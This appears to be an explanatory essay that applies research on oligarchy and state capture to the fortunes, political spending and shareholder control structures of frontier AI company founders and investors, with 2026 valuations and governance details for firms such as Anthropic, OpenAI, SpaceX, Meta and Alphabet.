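# What research on oligarchs implies for fortunes created by frontier AI

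## What oligarchy research studies and how far it applies to AI owners

Oligarchy research, mostly by political scientists and economists, studies how very rich people gain political power, what they use it for, and when governments make them obey. Aristotle, who gave the subject its name, defined oligarchy as rule by the wealthy. Modern scholars have studied ancient Rome, dictatorships such as Suharto's Indonesia, the countries that emerged from the Soviet bloc after 1989, and the United States. The founders and investors behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) are a new case, because their fortunes are growing while governments are still deciding how to regulate the technology. They may bend those governments to their interests, or the governments may control them. The older research bears on both possibilities, although most of it concerns other kinds of owners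 in other kinds of countries.

In *Oligarchy* (2011), Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, argues that wealth is what makes someone an oligarch, whatever their nationality and whether or not they hold office. His full definition, as quoted in a review on La Vie des idées, covers people who "command and control massive concentrations of material resources" that they can use to defend or enlarge their personal wealth or social position. This is more exact than everyday usage, in which an oligarch is usually a Russian billionaire with connections in the Kremlin.

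Oligarchs differ from elites, a wider group that includes everyone with far more power than an average citizen. Martin Luther King belonged to an elite because millions admired him, and a dictator belongs to one because he commands force. Winters pointed out in an interview for FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025) that a person can be both: a billionaire who wins a presidency joins the elite, and a minister who grows rich in office becomes an oligarch.

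### Wealth defence and the four types

According to Winters, oligarchs share one political aim, wealth defence, and may disagree about everything else. Wealth defence means protecting property and income from seizure, taxation and rivals. Some oligarchs stay passive and let others spend the time and money on it.

In the chapter *Ruling Oligarchies*, Winters explains that the danger to a fortune can come from the poor, from other oligarchs, or from a ruler or state. Someone also has to supply the force behind every claim to property. Winters sorts oligarchies into four types by whether the rich command violence themselves, and by whether they live under collective institutions or under fragmented, personal rule.

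In a warring oligarchy, each rich man defends his own domain with his own fighters. Winters interprets the chiefs of the ancient Thy region of Denmark as an example. In a ruling oligarchy, the rich govern together and partly disarm so that they stop attacking one another. The Roman Republic is the clearest example. Its rules on armies and force inside the city kept any single oligarch from ruling alone, until commanders such as Julius Caesar gained personal control of the legions.

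A sultanistic oligarchy has one ruler who holds the means of force. *Sultanistic Oligarchies* describes the other oligarchs as unarmed or outgunned, seldom ruling directly, and living under his protection. The model case is Suharto's Indonesia, where the president governed by managing fear and rewards while laws and institutions weakened. In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States, an impersonal state enforces property rights for everyone, so the rich don't need an army or a patron. Taxation, mainly of income, still threatens them, so they hire lawyers, accountants, bankers and lobbyists to defend against it. Winters calls these professionals the income defence industry and, in later work, the wealth defence industry.

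AI owners have no armies, so only the sultanistic and civil types of oligarchy are relevant to them. In a civil oligarchy the courts guarantee fortunes under general law, while in a sultanistic one a leader guarantees them, and access and punishment depend on his favour more than on general rules. He can withdraw the guarantee from one owner and leave the rest alone.

Winters's scheme depends on a motive, wealth defence, that he largely assumes. The reviewer on La Vie des idées objects that early chiefs may have gathered riches to keep power, rather than sought power to keep riches, and that Winters settles the matter by assumption. The objection has some force for AI, because a founder who puts a fortune back into training larger models may care more about the technology than about the money, and might then accept a higher tax more readily than a limit on data centres. Whether such founders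 are motivated by wealth defence has to be tested against their conduct. The same reviewer doubts that the United States should be called an oligarchy if its rich mainly control their own tax rates, and would speak instead of "oligarchic elements". The label matters little here, but the doubt points to a limit of Winters's American evidence, which is chiefly about taxes.

### What *The Blind Spot* adds about democracies

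Winters's 2026 book, *The Blind Spot*, is about why democracies do not keep fortunes in check, even though voters without wealth greatly outnumber the rich. He told Democracy Now! that the United States has become both more democratic and more unequal over its history. He accepts that the country is a democracy, but argues that the framers of the Constitution, meeting in 1787 amid a conflict between oligarchs and democrats, combined the power of citizens to participate with safeguards for concentrated wealth. He calls the outcome "participatory inequality", in which people who vote, speak and organise are taking part in an order that leaves the largest fortunes alone.

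According to the review in Prospect, Winters separates "vertical" conflict, between the very rich and everyone else, from "horizontal" conflict among everyone else over public services, crime or culture. In this account, the rich are safe as long as political conflict stays horizontal.

Winters's most concrete evidence again comes from tax. In 1973 Richard Jaffe, an investigator at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, obtained the secret client list of a Bahamian bank, which included very prominent Americans. The agency's new head, Donald Alexander, a tax lawyer, cut its intelligence budget and took action against the agents responsible. In under four years he quashed 482 of the 483 criminal tax cases against oligarchs that were being prepared for trial. The rich now favour large partnerships, which are private agreements among many parties. These are so tangled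 that, by Winters's figures, they have a 99.95 per cent chance of defeating an IRS inquiry.

Winters also compares the wealth gap in ancient Rome with that in the United States. The richest Roman senators had about 16,000 times the wealth of an ordinary person in the empire. The average member of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans, has about 140,000 times the wealth of the median American. The comparison is loose because 400 people are a much smaller share of the American population than the roughly 600 senators were of the empire's, and a smaller share at the top always has a higher average wealth.

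Two points in this later work matter for AI owners. First, they need not appear in politics themselves. Winters told PBS that wealth "sets in motion others", so an oligarch can play golf while hired professionals do the work. Second, appearing in politics is risky, because people get angry more easily at a named billionaire than at an impersonal system. In *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable*, Jan-Werner Müller (2025), who teaches politics at Princeton, applied this to the technology leaders who sat in front of the cabinet at Donald Trump's second inauguration. He thinks such prominence helps opponents to mobilise, though he adds that the public so far seemed resigned. Winters expects fundamental change only in deep crises such as wars and depressions.

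### State capture and state discipline

Owners' goals alone don't determine what they get. In state capture, private owners shape laws and official decisions to their own advantage. In state discipline, a government makes owners obey it, through general law or through selective reward and punishment. A country can have both at once, as in Suharto's Indonesia, where tycoons had protected fortunes but no safety from Suharto himself.

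The best-known measurements of capture come from a survey of firms by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. In *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) used it to separate three relations that people often lump together as corruption or cronyism. They define capture narrowly, as a firm privately paying officials or politicians to shape laws, decrees and regulations, for example by buying a legislator's vote on a bill. Influence is shaping those rules without payment. Administrative corruption is paying to bend how existing rules are applied, such as paying a policeman to forget a traffic fine.

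*Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, by Hellman and Kaufmann, describes a survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. Interviewers met the firms' owners or managers in late 1999. The sample included 125 to 150 firms from most countries, 250 each from Poland and Ukraine, and 550 from Russia. Firms were chosen at random, with quotas for size and ownership.

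Years later, in *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann explained the two-part measure of capture to a South African commission of inquiry. Interviewers asked each firm whether it had been directly and significantly affected by private payments to officials meant to sway decisions in parliament, the executive, the criminal or civil courts, the central bank or the political parties. The share of firms that said yes measured the extent of capture in a country. Separately, the researchers identified the firms that had made such payments themselves and called them captor firms.

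In high-capture countries, the captors grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property had become more secure. The same conduct brought few advantages in low-capture countries. Capture also hurt everyone else. Business as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones, a loss that Hellman and colleagues put at about ten percentage points over three years. Firms that paid petty bribes got no specific benefit from them.

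Firms with influence also did well, without paying officials. These were mostly large incumbents whose formal ties to the state predated the transition. Newcomers lacked such ties and paid officials for the protection that the incumbents had inherited.

These are correlations from a single round of interviews, and some of the causation may run backwards, since a fast-growing firm has more money for bribes. A random sample of 125 companies will also usually miss the few very large ones that a country's oligarchs own. The figures therefore describe how capture benefits firms in general, and extending them to the very richest owners is an inference, though a natural one.

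Open donations and lobbying by AI owners would count at most as influence, not capture, in the survey's sense. Hellman and Kaufmann later widened the idea of capture, arguing that whoever captures the rules also decides what is legal, so lobbying and campaign finance can serve the same purpose as bribes. They cite a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries, in which many rich countries had little bribery but widespread capture once quasi-legal forms were counted. Capture was much higher in the United States than in Scandinavia. The 2004 survey recorded what executives believed about their countries, which is weaker evidence than a firm's report of its own payments, and it is more than twenty years old.

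### Which people in AI fit the definition

Müller, following Winters, distinguishes oligarchs from other people by whether they can afford the income defence industry, which sells shell companies and specialist advice. Even well-paid professionals cannot afford these services, so an AI engineer with an excellent salary does not count as an oligarch.

Among AI owners, founders with large stakes best fit the research on oligarchs. Prospect's guest list for the 2025 inauguration includes several people whose companies build AI, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google. When most of an owner's wealth is in one company, defending the fortune is nearly the same as defending the company, so research on firms is easy to combine with research on individuals.

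Investors fit Winters's definition of an oligarch, but the definition is harder to apply when they also direct other people's money. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and, according to Prospect, a key member of Trump's transition team, is rich and also directs other people's money. The definition is based on command over resources, so a fund adds to its manager's power only to the extent that he can use it for his own wealth or position.

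Executives who run a firm but own little of it are hard to classify. Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended the same inauguration as chief executives. Someone in that role directs lobbying budgets, hiring and enormous computing resources, but a board can quickly take all of that away. On a strict reading, such a person belongs to an elite because their power comes from a post, and becomes an oligarch only on acquiring a fortune that would outlast the post. The classification therefore depends on how much each executive owns.

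Claims about wealth defence are about wealthy people, so they have little bearing on an executive without a fortune. The findings on capture apply to an AI company whoever runs it, because they are about firms.

### What carries over from the older evidence

Most quantitative evidence on capture comes from countries where courts were weak and the largest fortunes were in metals, energy and banking. Owners there often held assets that the state had recently handed out and could take back. AI fortunes, by contrast, consist largely of shares in companies that their founders and investors built.

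The size of the captors' gains depends on those conditions. Captors prospered only where officials sold favours widely, so we should not expect a company that buys a law in a well-governed country to double its growth. The gain in secure property depends on the conditions even more clearly. Firms paid for private protection because the state did not protect their property, and an owner whose title any court will uphold does not need to buy protection. That changes if the courts become unreliable, or if a firm's value comes to depend on official permissions that a government can grant to one company and refuse to another.

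Hellman and Kaufmann give a more specific reason why the transition countries were so exposed. These countries were redistributing property and rewriting the basic rules of their economies at the same time. This applies only partly to AI, because no government is handing out the companies. But many governments are writing the first rules for the industry, and its owners are already rich enough to take part in the drafting.

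Other findings depend less on the region. *Far From Home* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2002) used the same survey data and found signs that foreign investors in badly governed countries may make state capture worse, so owners from elsewhere did not reliably bring better habits. This suggests that owners capture states when the setting rewards it, and that American AI owners, though accustomed to general law, would probably learn to court a ruler's favour if doing so became profitable.

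In the former Soviet bloc, captor firms that had gained from half-finished reforms used their influence to keep the reforms half-finished. The economist George Stigler had described a similar pattern outside the bloc in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Even without a collapsing state, this can happen when rules concentrate gains among a few and spread costs thinly across many, as rules for a young AI industry can.

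It is harder to say how far the findings on what restrains capture apply elsewhere. Among the transition countries, moving from partial to fuller civil liberties went with a capture economy 15 to 30 percentage points smaller, and countries that changed governments more often made more progress with reform. Competition for political influence should make capture harder anywhere, but these estimates apply only to the transition countries. The United States had full civil liberties and regular elections in 2004, and executives still reported a good deal of capture there. The interviews in the transition countries also date from late 1999, so they cannot show how long capture lasts. Within a year, Vladimir Putin had struck his bargain with Russia's business leaders, and some of the owners who had seemed to control the state were starting to obey it.

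## How frontier AI fortunes are made and how long they may last

Many of the Russian owners who accepted Putin's terms had bought their companies cheaply from the state in the 1990s. AI founders, by contrast, usually start with shares in a company that owns very little, and become rich when others pay a high price for a few of those shares. Their wealth is mostly an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of shares they hold by the price at which a much smaller number last sold.

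### How a stake becomes a fortune

A private company gets its first prices from funding rounds, in which investors buy newly issued shares. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The new investors received about 6.7 per cent of the company, and the older shares were worth the other $900 billion. Someone who owned 1 per cent before the round owned about 0.93 per cent afterwards, a reduction called dilution. The holding was still worth about $9 billion, because 1 per cent of $900 billion is about the same as 0.93 per cent of $965 billion. Founders lose money from dilution only when the company sells new shares for less than they are worth.

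The fortune comes from the rise in share price between funding rounds, which applies to every existing share even though nobody has offered to buy them all. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its holding in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from a revaluation after a funding round. The rising price produced a loss in Anthropic's own accounts. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), of which $94.3 billion reflected changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors could convert into shares.

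Before a company goes public, its founders and employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it, often through a tender offer, in which approved investors buy shares from staff. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. A public listing, or IPO, lets anyone trade the shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. About 956 million of them were new shares, so nearly all the money went to the company rather than its existing owners (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*).

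Within two days, journalists' valuations of Anthropic ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. Part of the range came from the share price, which moved between $85 and $115, and much of the rest came from how many shares each journalist counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, gave $1.1 trillion at $85 a share, which implies about 13 billion shares, probably only those already issued. Ortutay gave $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares and seems to include options and convertible notes.

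### From shares to political cash

Anthropic's filing shows how much each co-founder owns, which gives a rough idea of what one of them could spend. Each of the seven held about 240 million shares before the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used the filing to estimate that there were 16.9 billion shares in total, including options and convertible notes. Each stake was therefore about 1.4 per cent, which the 956 million new shares diluted to just under 1.35 per cent. At $85 a share, each stake was worth about $20 billion.

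Each co-founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing, for $280 million. A tax rate of 37 per cent, roughly the combined top federal and Californian rates on long-held shares, would leave $177 million. The seven have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, so suppose that a co-founder treats only a fifth of the remaining stake, or about $4.1 billion, as personal money. Once any restrictions that follow a listing have ended, a cautious bank might lend a quarter of the value of those shares, or about $1 billion. The co-founder would keep the shares and owe no tax on the loan, because a loan is not income. This hypothetical loan and the after-tax proceeds would total about $1.2 billion, or 6 per cent of the original stake, before interest and fees.

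That is still a lot of money in politics. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has spent $102 million fighting a proposed Californian tax on billionaires that could cost him $13 billion, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside Burleigh's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (2026). His spending is less than 1 per cent of the tax he hopes to avoid, which fits Winters's idea of wealth defence. A co-founder in the example could pay for the same campaign from the share sale without borrowing. So the difficulty of selling a large stake does little to limit political spending, though it would matter more to someone buying a television network.

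Borrowing against shares exposes the owner to a fall in their price. If the price halves, a loan that was a quarter of the collateral's value becomes half of it, and the bank may demand more shares or sell the ones it holds. A government that can move the share price, for example by cancelling a contract, therefore has power over the owner's private finances as well as the company.

### The largest holdings in late 2026

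Elon Musk became the first person with a reported fortune above $1 trillion on 12 June 2026, when shares in his rocket company SpaceX began trading. His fortune reached almost $1.05 trillion that day, according to South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026). SpaceX counts as an AI company because Musk had merged xAI, the maker of the Grok models, into it in February. Fakti's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* gives the combined value as $1.25 trillion.

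Musk's fortune has fluctuated. It peaked at $1.45 trillion, according to Mixnews' *Маск обогнал совокупное состояние трех ближайших миллиардеров на $60 млрд* (2026), and fell below $700 billion at one point in the summer. It passed $1 trillion again in October, when International Business Times' *Elon Musk Is a Trillionaire Again as SpaceX Stock Soars* noted that SpaceX and Tesla, his car company, made up more than 98 per cent of it. By 3 December it was $902 billion on Bloomberg's index, according to TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026).

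Even the number of SpaceX shares Musk owns is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Trillionaire Milestone Is Step Closer With SpaceX Filing* (2026) cites the company's prospectus for a figure of about 5.1 billion, plus some 350 million options to buy more at $8.39. A later Bloomberg estimate, cited in Radio Generation's *Elon Musk reclaims trillionaire status as Tesla, SpaceX shares surge* (2026), is 4.76 billion shares. SpaceX closed at $133.59 on 27 November, according to TASS's *Elon Musk’s wealth jumps by almost $40 billion in last 24 hours*, slightly below the $135 buyers paid in the listing. At that closing price, the two share counts differ by about $45 billion, more than the combined fortunes of two Anthropic co-founders.

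This is also only loosely an AI fortune. Semafor reported from the prospectus that SpaceX's satellite business earned $7.1 billion in adjusted profit in 2025, while its AI arm lost $1.2 billion. Some of the AI income comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its chips and data centres, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That would be $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

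The other large fortunes are much smaller than Musk's. The October figures below come from the Forbes list in Mint's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*. Technology shares fell afterwards, so the figures are probably too high for December.

| Owner | Main company | Estimated fortune | Date in 2026 and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | $902 billion | 3 December, TASS |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | $372 billion | 3 December, TASS |
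| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | $254 billion | 5 October, Mint |
| Larry Page | Alphabet (Google) | $252 billion | 3 December, TASS |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet (Google) | $235 billion | 3 December, TASS |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $207 billion | 5 October, Mint |
| Each Anthropic co-founder | Anthropic | about $20 billion | 20 November, Quiroz-Gutierrez |

Huang lost his post as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in the autumn, but losing the job does not take away a founder's shares.

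OpenAI has no market price yet. It has moved its listing to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). That valuation is only an asking price until the round closes. In September the company had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but too few investors were interested.

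Fortunes at the Chinese laboratories are even harder to compare. Liang Wenfeng's DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund he co-founded. It did so without the series of outside funding rounds that set valuations for its American rivals. But Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their founders' stakes have a market price.

### The comparison with Rockefeller

John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, is the usual comparison for a fortune of this size. A common estimate puts his wealth in 1913 at about $900 million, or 2.3 per cent of that year's American national output of about $39 billion. If American output is now about $32 trillion, Musk's $902 billion is 2.8 per cent of it. Musk's share was about 4.5 per cent at its peak, roughly twice Rockefeller's, and slightly below Rockefeller's at its summer low.

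In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman writes that American wealth is far more concentrated today than in the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period when Rockefeller rose. His claim is about the richest Americans as a group, so comparing two men can neither prove nor refute it.

Rockefeller's fortune was larger than the federal government's 1913 spending of roughly $700 million. The government now spends about $7 trillion a year, nearly eight times Musk's fortune. It also controls far more contracts, permits and investigations than it did in Rockefeller's time. A record fortune therefore doesn't show that owners have gained power relative to the state.

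### Where the wealth comes from

In Russia's loans-for-shares scheme of 1995, bankers lent money to the government and ended up with large stakes in oil and metals companies at a fraction of their later value. The assets already existed, and who got them depended on political access. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, is mostly a return on something new. The company began selling its models only in early 2023, and customers paid it $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to A News.

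Scarcity and government contracts have also contributed to these fortunes. Advanced chips are in short supply, so their owners can charge high prices, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. The American government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, according to Semafor. When the government pays for a satellite launch, it gets a service in return, but officials can favour one supplier over another or stop buying.

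How a fortune was made affects how easily a government can seize it. When a ruler takes back a mine that an earlier government sold for very little, he can present the seizure as justice. Seizing a company from the founders who built it looks more like theft and frightens other founders. This should give AI owners better protection than the Russian oligarchs had.

The protection may be weaker than the founders expect, though, because voters can accept that a founder invented something and still resent how it affects them. Ortutay mentions growing anti-AI sentiment among the public and the chance of a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress. Anger over data centres arguably helped the Democrats to their large victory in the November midterm elections, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Many writers and artists also object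 that companies trained models on their work without paying them.

### Whether the rents will last

Economists use the word rent for income above what is needed to keep an asset in its present use. Anthropic's valuation depends almost entirely on rents it has yet to earn. Its sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, but it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and analysts at Goldman Sachs do not expect a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Investors who buy shares at a valuation of $1.1 trillion or more are betting that the company will still have an advantage in the 2030s.

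The speed of imitation is a good reason to doubt that frontier AI fortunes will last. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the learned numbers that make it work. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. If that still holds, a laboratory can charge a premium for a given level of ability for only a few months before a nearly free substitute appears. But the estimate is more than a year old and rests on test scores, while large customers also pay for reliability and support.

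Prices have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These declines are weaker evidence against rents than they appear, because costs were also falling and customers kept moving to better models. Anthropic's nine-month revenue was about 13 times that of a year earlier.

The leading company also changes. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 valued it above OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the company had a difficult first half of the year and at first struggled to win customers for its coding tools (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, 2026). Its annualised revenue then grew by 70 per cent from the second quarter to the third. Two companies that can overtake each other within months have little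 power to keep prices high for long.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. The opposing argument is that training a frontier model is enormously expensive while serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest firm can spread its training costs over the most sales. But serving customers also takes many chips, and several companies have so far found the money to train competing models. The evidence from 2026 supports Salib and Goldstein's view to the extent that it points away from a single winner, but a market with three or four firms can still produce large rents if nobody else can afford to enter.

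Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. No ordinary start-up could sign such contracts, and this is the best argument that the rents will last. But the same contracts could ruin a company that falls behind, since $70 billion is most of a year's sales at the October rate and the company owes it even if demand falls short.

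A laboratory with the best model could extend its lead by using that model to write code and run experiments, which would speed up development of the next one. Rivals can do the same with their own models, so the effect depends on how much more useful the best model is than the second best. If the effect were already strong, leads should be getting longer. OpenAI's recovery within one quarter suggests that the effect isn't yet strong enough to settle the race, though one recovery is weak evidence about a process that could accelerate.

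Rents for the industry as a whole therefore look safer than rents for any one laboratory, and the biggest investors have diversified accordingly. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google about 13 per cent. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures, these stakes were worth about $316 billion together, more than twice the $142 billion held by the seven co-founders. Page and Brin therefore gain something even when Anthropic takes business from Google. Diversifying in this way protects no one if demand for AI as a whole disappoints. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic with chips and computing, were among the buyers of another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, so they would lose money on those shares at the same time as their orders shrank.

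A personal fortune can outlast the rents that created it. Rockefeller's fortune peaked about two years after the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, because he kept shares in the successor companies and their prices rose. An AI founder who sells early and buys other assets can stay very rich after the company loses its technological lead. A founder who stays invested has a reason to seek political help while the company is still strong, such as rules that are expensive for newcomers or that restrict open-weight models. Founders may therefore be more likely to attempt regulatory capture when their rents are insecure.

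### Pledges to give the money away

Anthropic's co-founders have made the largest specific promise, a pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would be worth about $114 billion at the price on 20 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay, in which he warned that extreme concentration of wealth could break society. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and leaves the timing and recipients open (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of their wealth, but it is not legally binding either.

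A founder who breaks such a promise would damage their reputation and perhaps lose the trust of employees who joined partly because of the promise, but no recipient can sue for the money.

Some gifts have already been made, not just pledged. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a separate Public Benefit Fund, which can support non-profits or pay money directly to groups of people. This gift is the company's and does not count towards the founders' pledges. Amodei himself has irrevocably moved 4.6 million shares, just under 2 per cent of his holding, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes.

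Giving wealth away reduces an owner's political power only if control goes with it. A donor who directs a large foundation still controls a great deal of money, although the law limits its use for private gain and bars the foundation from backing candidates. Anthropic's co-founders can give away up to 98 per cent of their shares and still keep their part in the founders' joint vote. Amodei still votes the shares in his donor-advised funds under proxy agreements.

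## How founders keep control with a minority of the shares

Most companies give each share one vote, so founders lose control as they sell or give away shares. Many founders of technology companies avoid this with dual-class shares. They keep shares with extra votes, usually ten each, and the public buys shares with one vote or none.

### The arithmetic of dual-class shares

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of all the shares, each with k votes, and every other share has one vote. The founder then has kf votes for every 1 − f votes held by everyone else, so the founder's share of the votes is

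kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 13 per cent of the shares has 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or about 60 per cent, of the votes. More generally, a founder who holds a fraction f of the shares, with k votes each, has a majority when kf is greater than 1 − f, which is the same as f being greater than 1 / (k + 1). If k is 10, the founder needs more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1 per cent.

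AI companies benefit from multi-vote shares more than most companies do because they keep selling shares to pay for chips. If a founder starts with 30 per cent of the shares, each with ten votes, and all other shares have one vote, the company can sell enough one-vote shares to more than triple its total before the founder loses the majority of votes. Selling shares with no votes lets the founder keep the majority with an even smaller stake. If a fraction n of all shares has no vote and each founder share has k votes, the founder needs just over (1 − n) / (k + 1) of all shares.

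### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, fits the formula almost exactly. He owns nearly all of the ten-vote shares, which gives him 61 per cent of the votes with roughly 13 per cent of the stock, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's board can dismiss him, but he can replace the board and decide any vote on changing the share structure.

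Other shareholders would like to change Meta's dual-class structure. A proposal on it won 26.5 per cent of the vote in May 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Based on the share counts in Meta (2026), Zuckerberg held about two-thirds of the votes represented at the meeting. If he voted against the proposal, more than three-quarters of the other votes supported it.

At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7 per cent of the votes, though their ten-vote shares make up about 6 per cent of the company. If every other share had one vote, they would need more than one eleventh of the company for a majority. About 45 per cent of Alphabet's shares have no vote, which lowers the threshold to 5 per cent. Neither man has a majority alone, but together they can replace the board that employs the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They can also block proposals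 such as the one in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, which would phase out unequal votes within about seven years. All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's 2026 meeting failed.

Elon Musk has more protection at SpaceX, which now includes xAI. He has about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By the filing's share counts, he holds about 46 per cent of the shares, including 1.3 billion that he can vote but has not yet earned. He earns most of these only if SpaceX reaches a series of market-value targets and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market-value targets and very large data centres in space. The unearned shares carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company. Without them, Musk has about 4.77 billion shares,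 which probably explains the lower of Bloomberg's two counts of his holding.

Musk could keep control with far fewer votes than he has. The ten-vote shares, called Class B, elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that this right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk owns 91.6 per cent of the class, and other people own the rest, about 477 million shares. He could therefore sell down to just over 477 million Class B shares, about 3.7 per cent of the company, and still choose most of the board.

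The same class vote protects Musk's job, because only holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Even directors he has chosen cannot dismiss him. In Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, called the provision uncommon, because controlling owners usually rely on their power to replace the board. Class B holders must also approve any change that weakens their rights, and the company can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

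### Control without a large stake

OpenAI and Anthropic separate votes from ownership in other ways. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held about 26 per cent of the company after its 2025 restructuring, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. But the Foundation alone appoints every director of the company and can replace them, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. Those directors can dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and if they refused, the Foundation could appoint others who would.

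Many of the same people sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The Foundation announced David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors of both at the same time, and OpenAI lists Altman among the Foundation's directors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with experience in government, is an exception. The Foundation says he joined its board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's.

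The Foundation also can't change the rules freely. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a critical review of the outcome. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must put its mission above shareholders' interests, and the Foundation can halt the release of a model. OpenAI would probably have to negotiate with the attorneys general again before weakening these terms.

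Anthropic divides control between its seven co-founders and a trust. Through Founder LLC, the co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder who remains in the LLC has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another special share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

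Ordinary dual-class shares would not have reliably kept Anthropic's founders in control. Together they own about 9.3 per cent of the company, counting options and convertible notes, so shares with ten votes each would give them barely half of the votes. If they kept their promise to give away 80 per cent, their share of the votes would fall to about 16 per cent. The Class F share avoids this because its voting power does not depend on the founders' economic stake and cannot be diluted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

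The four directors the Trust elects are a majority of the board, so they could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if all the other founders objected. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Non-founder employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes on a narrow set of issues. The Trust's control over the board therefore depends partly on how employees would react to its decisions.

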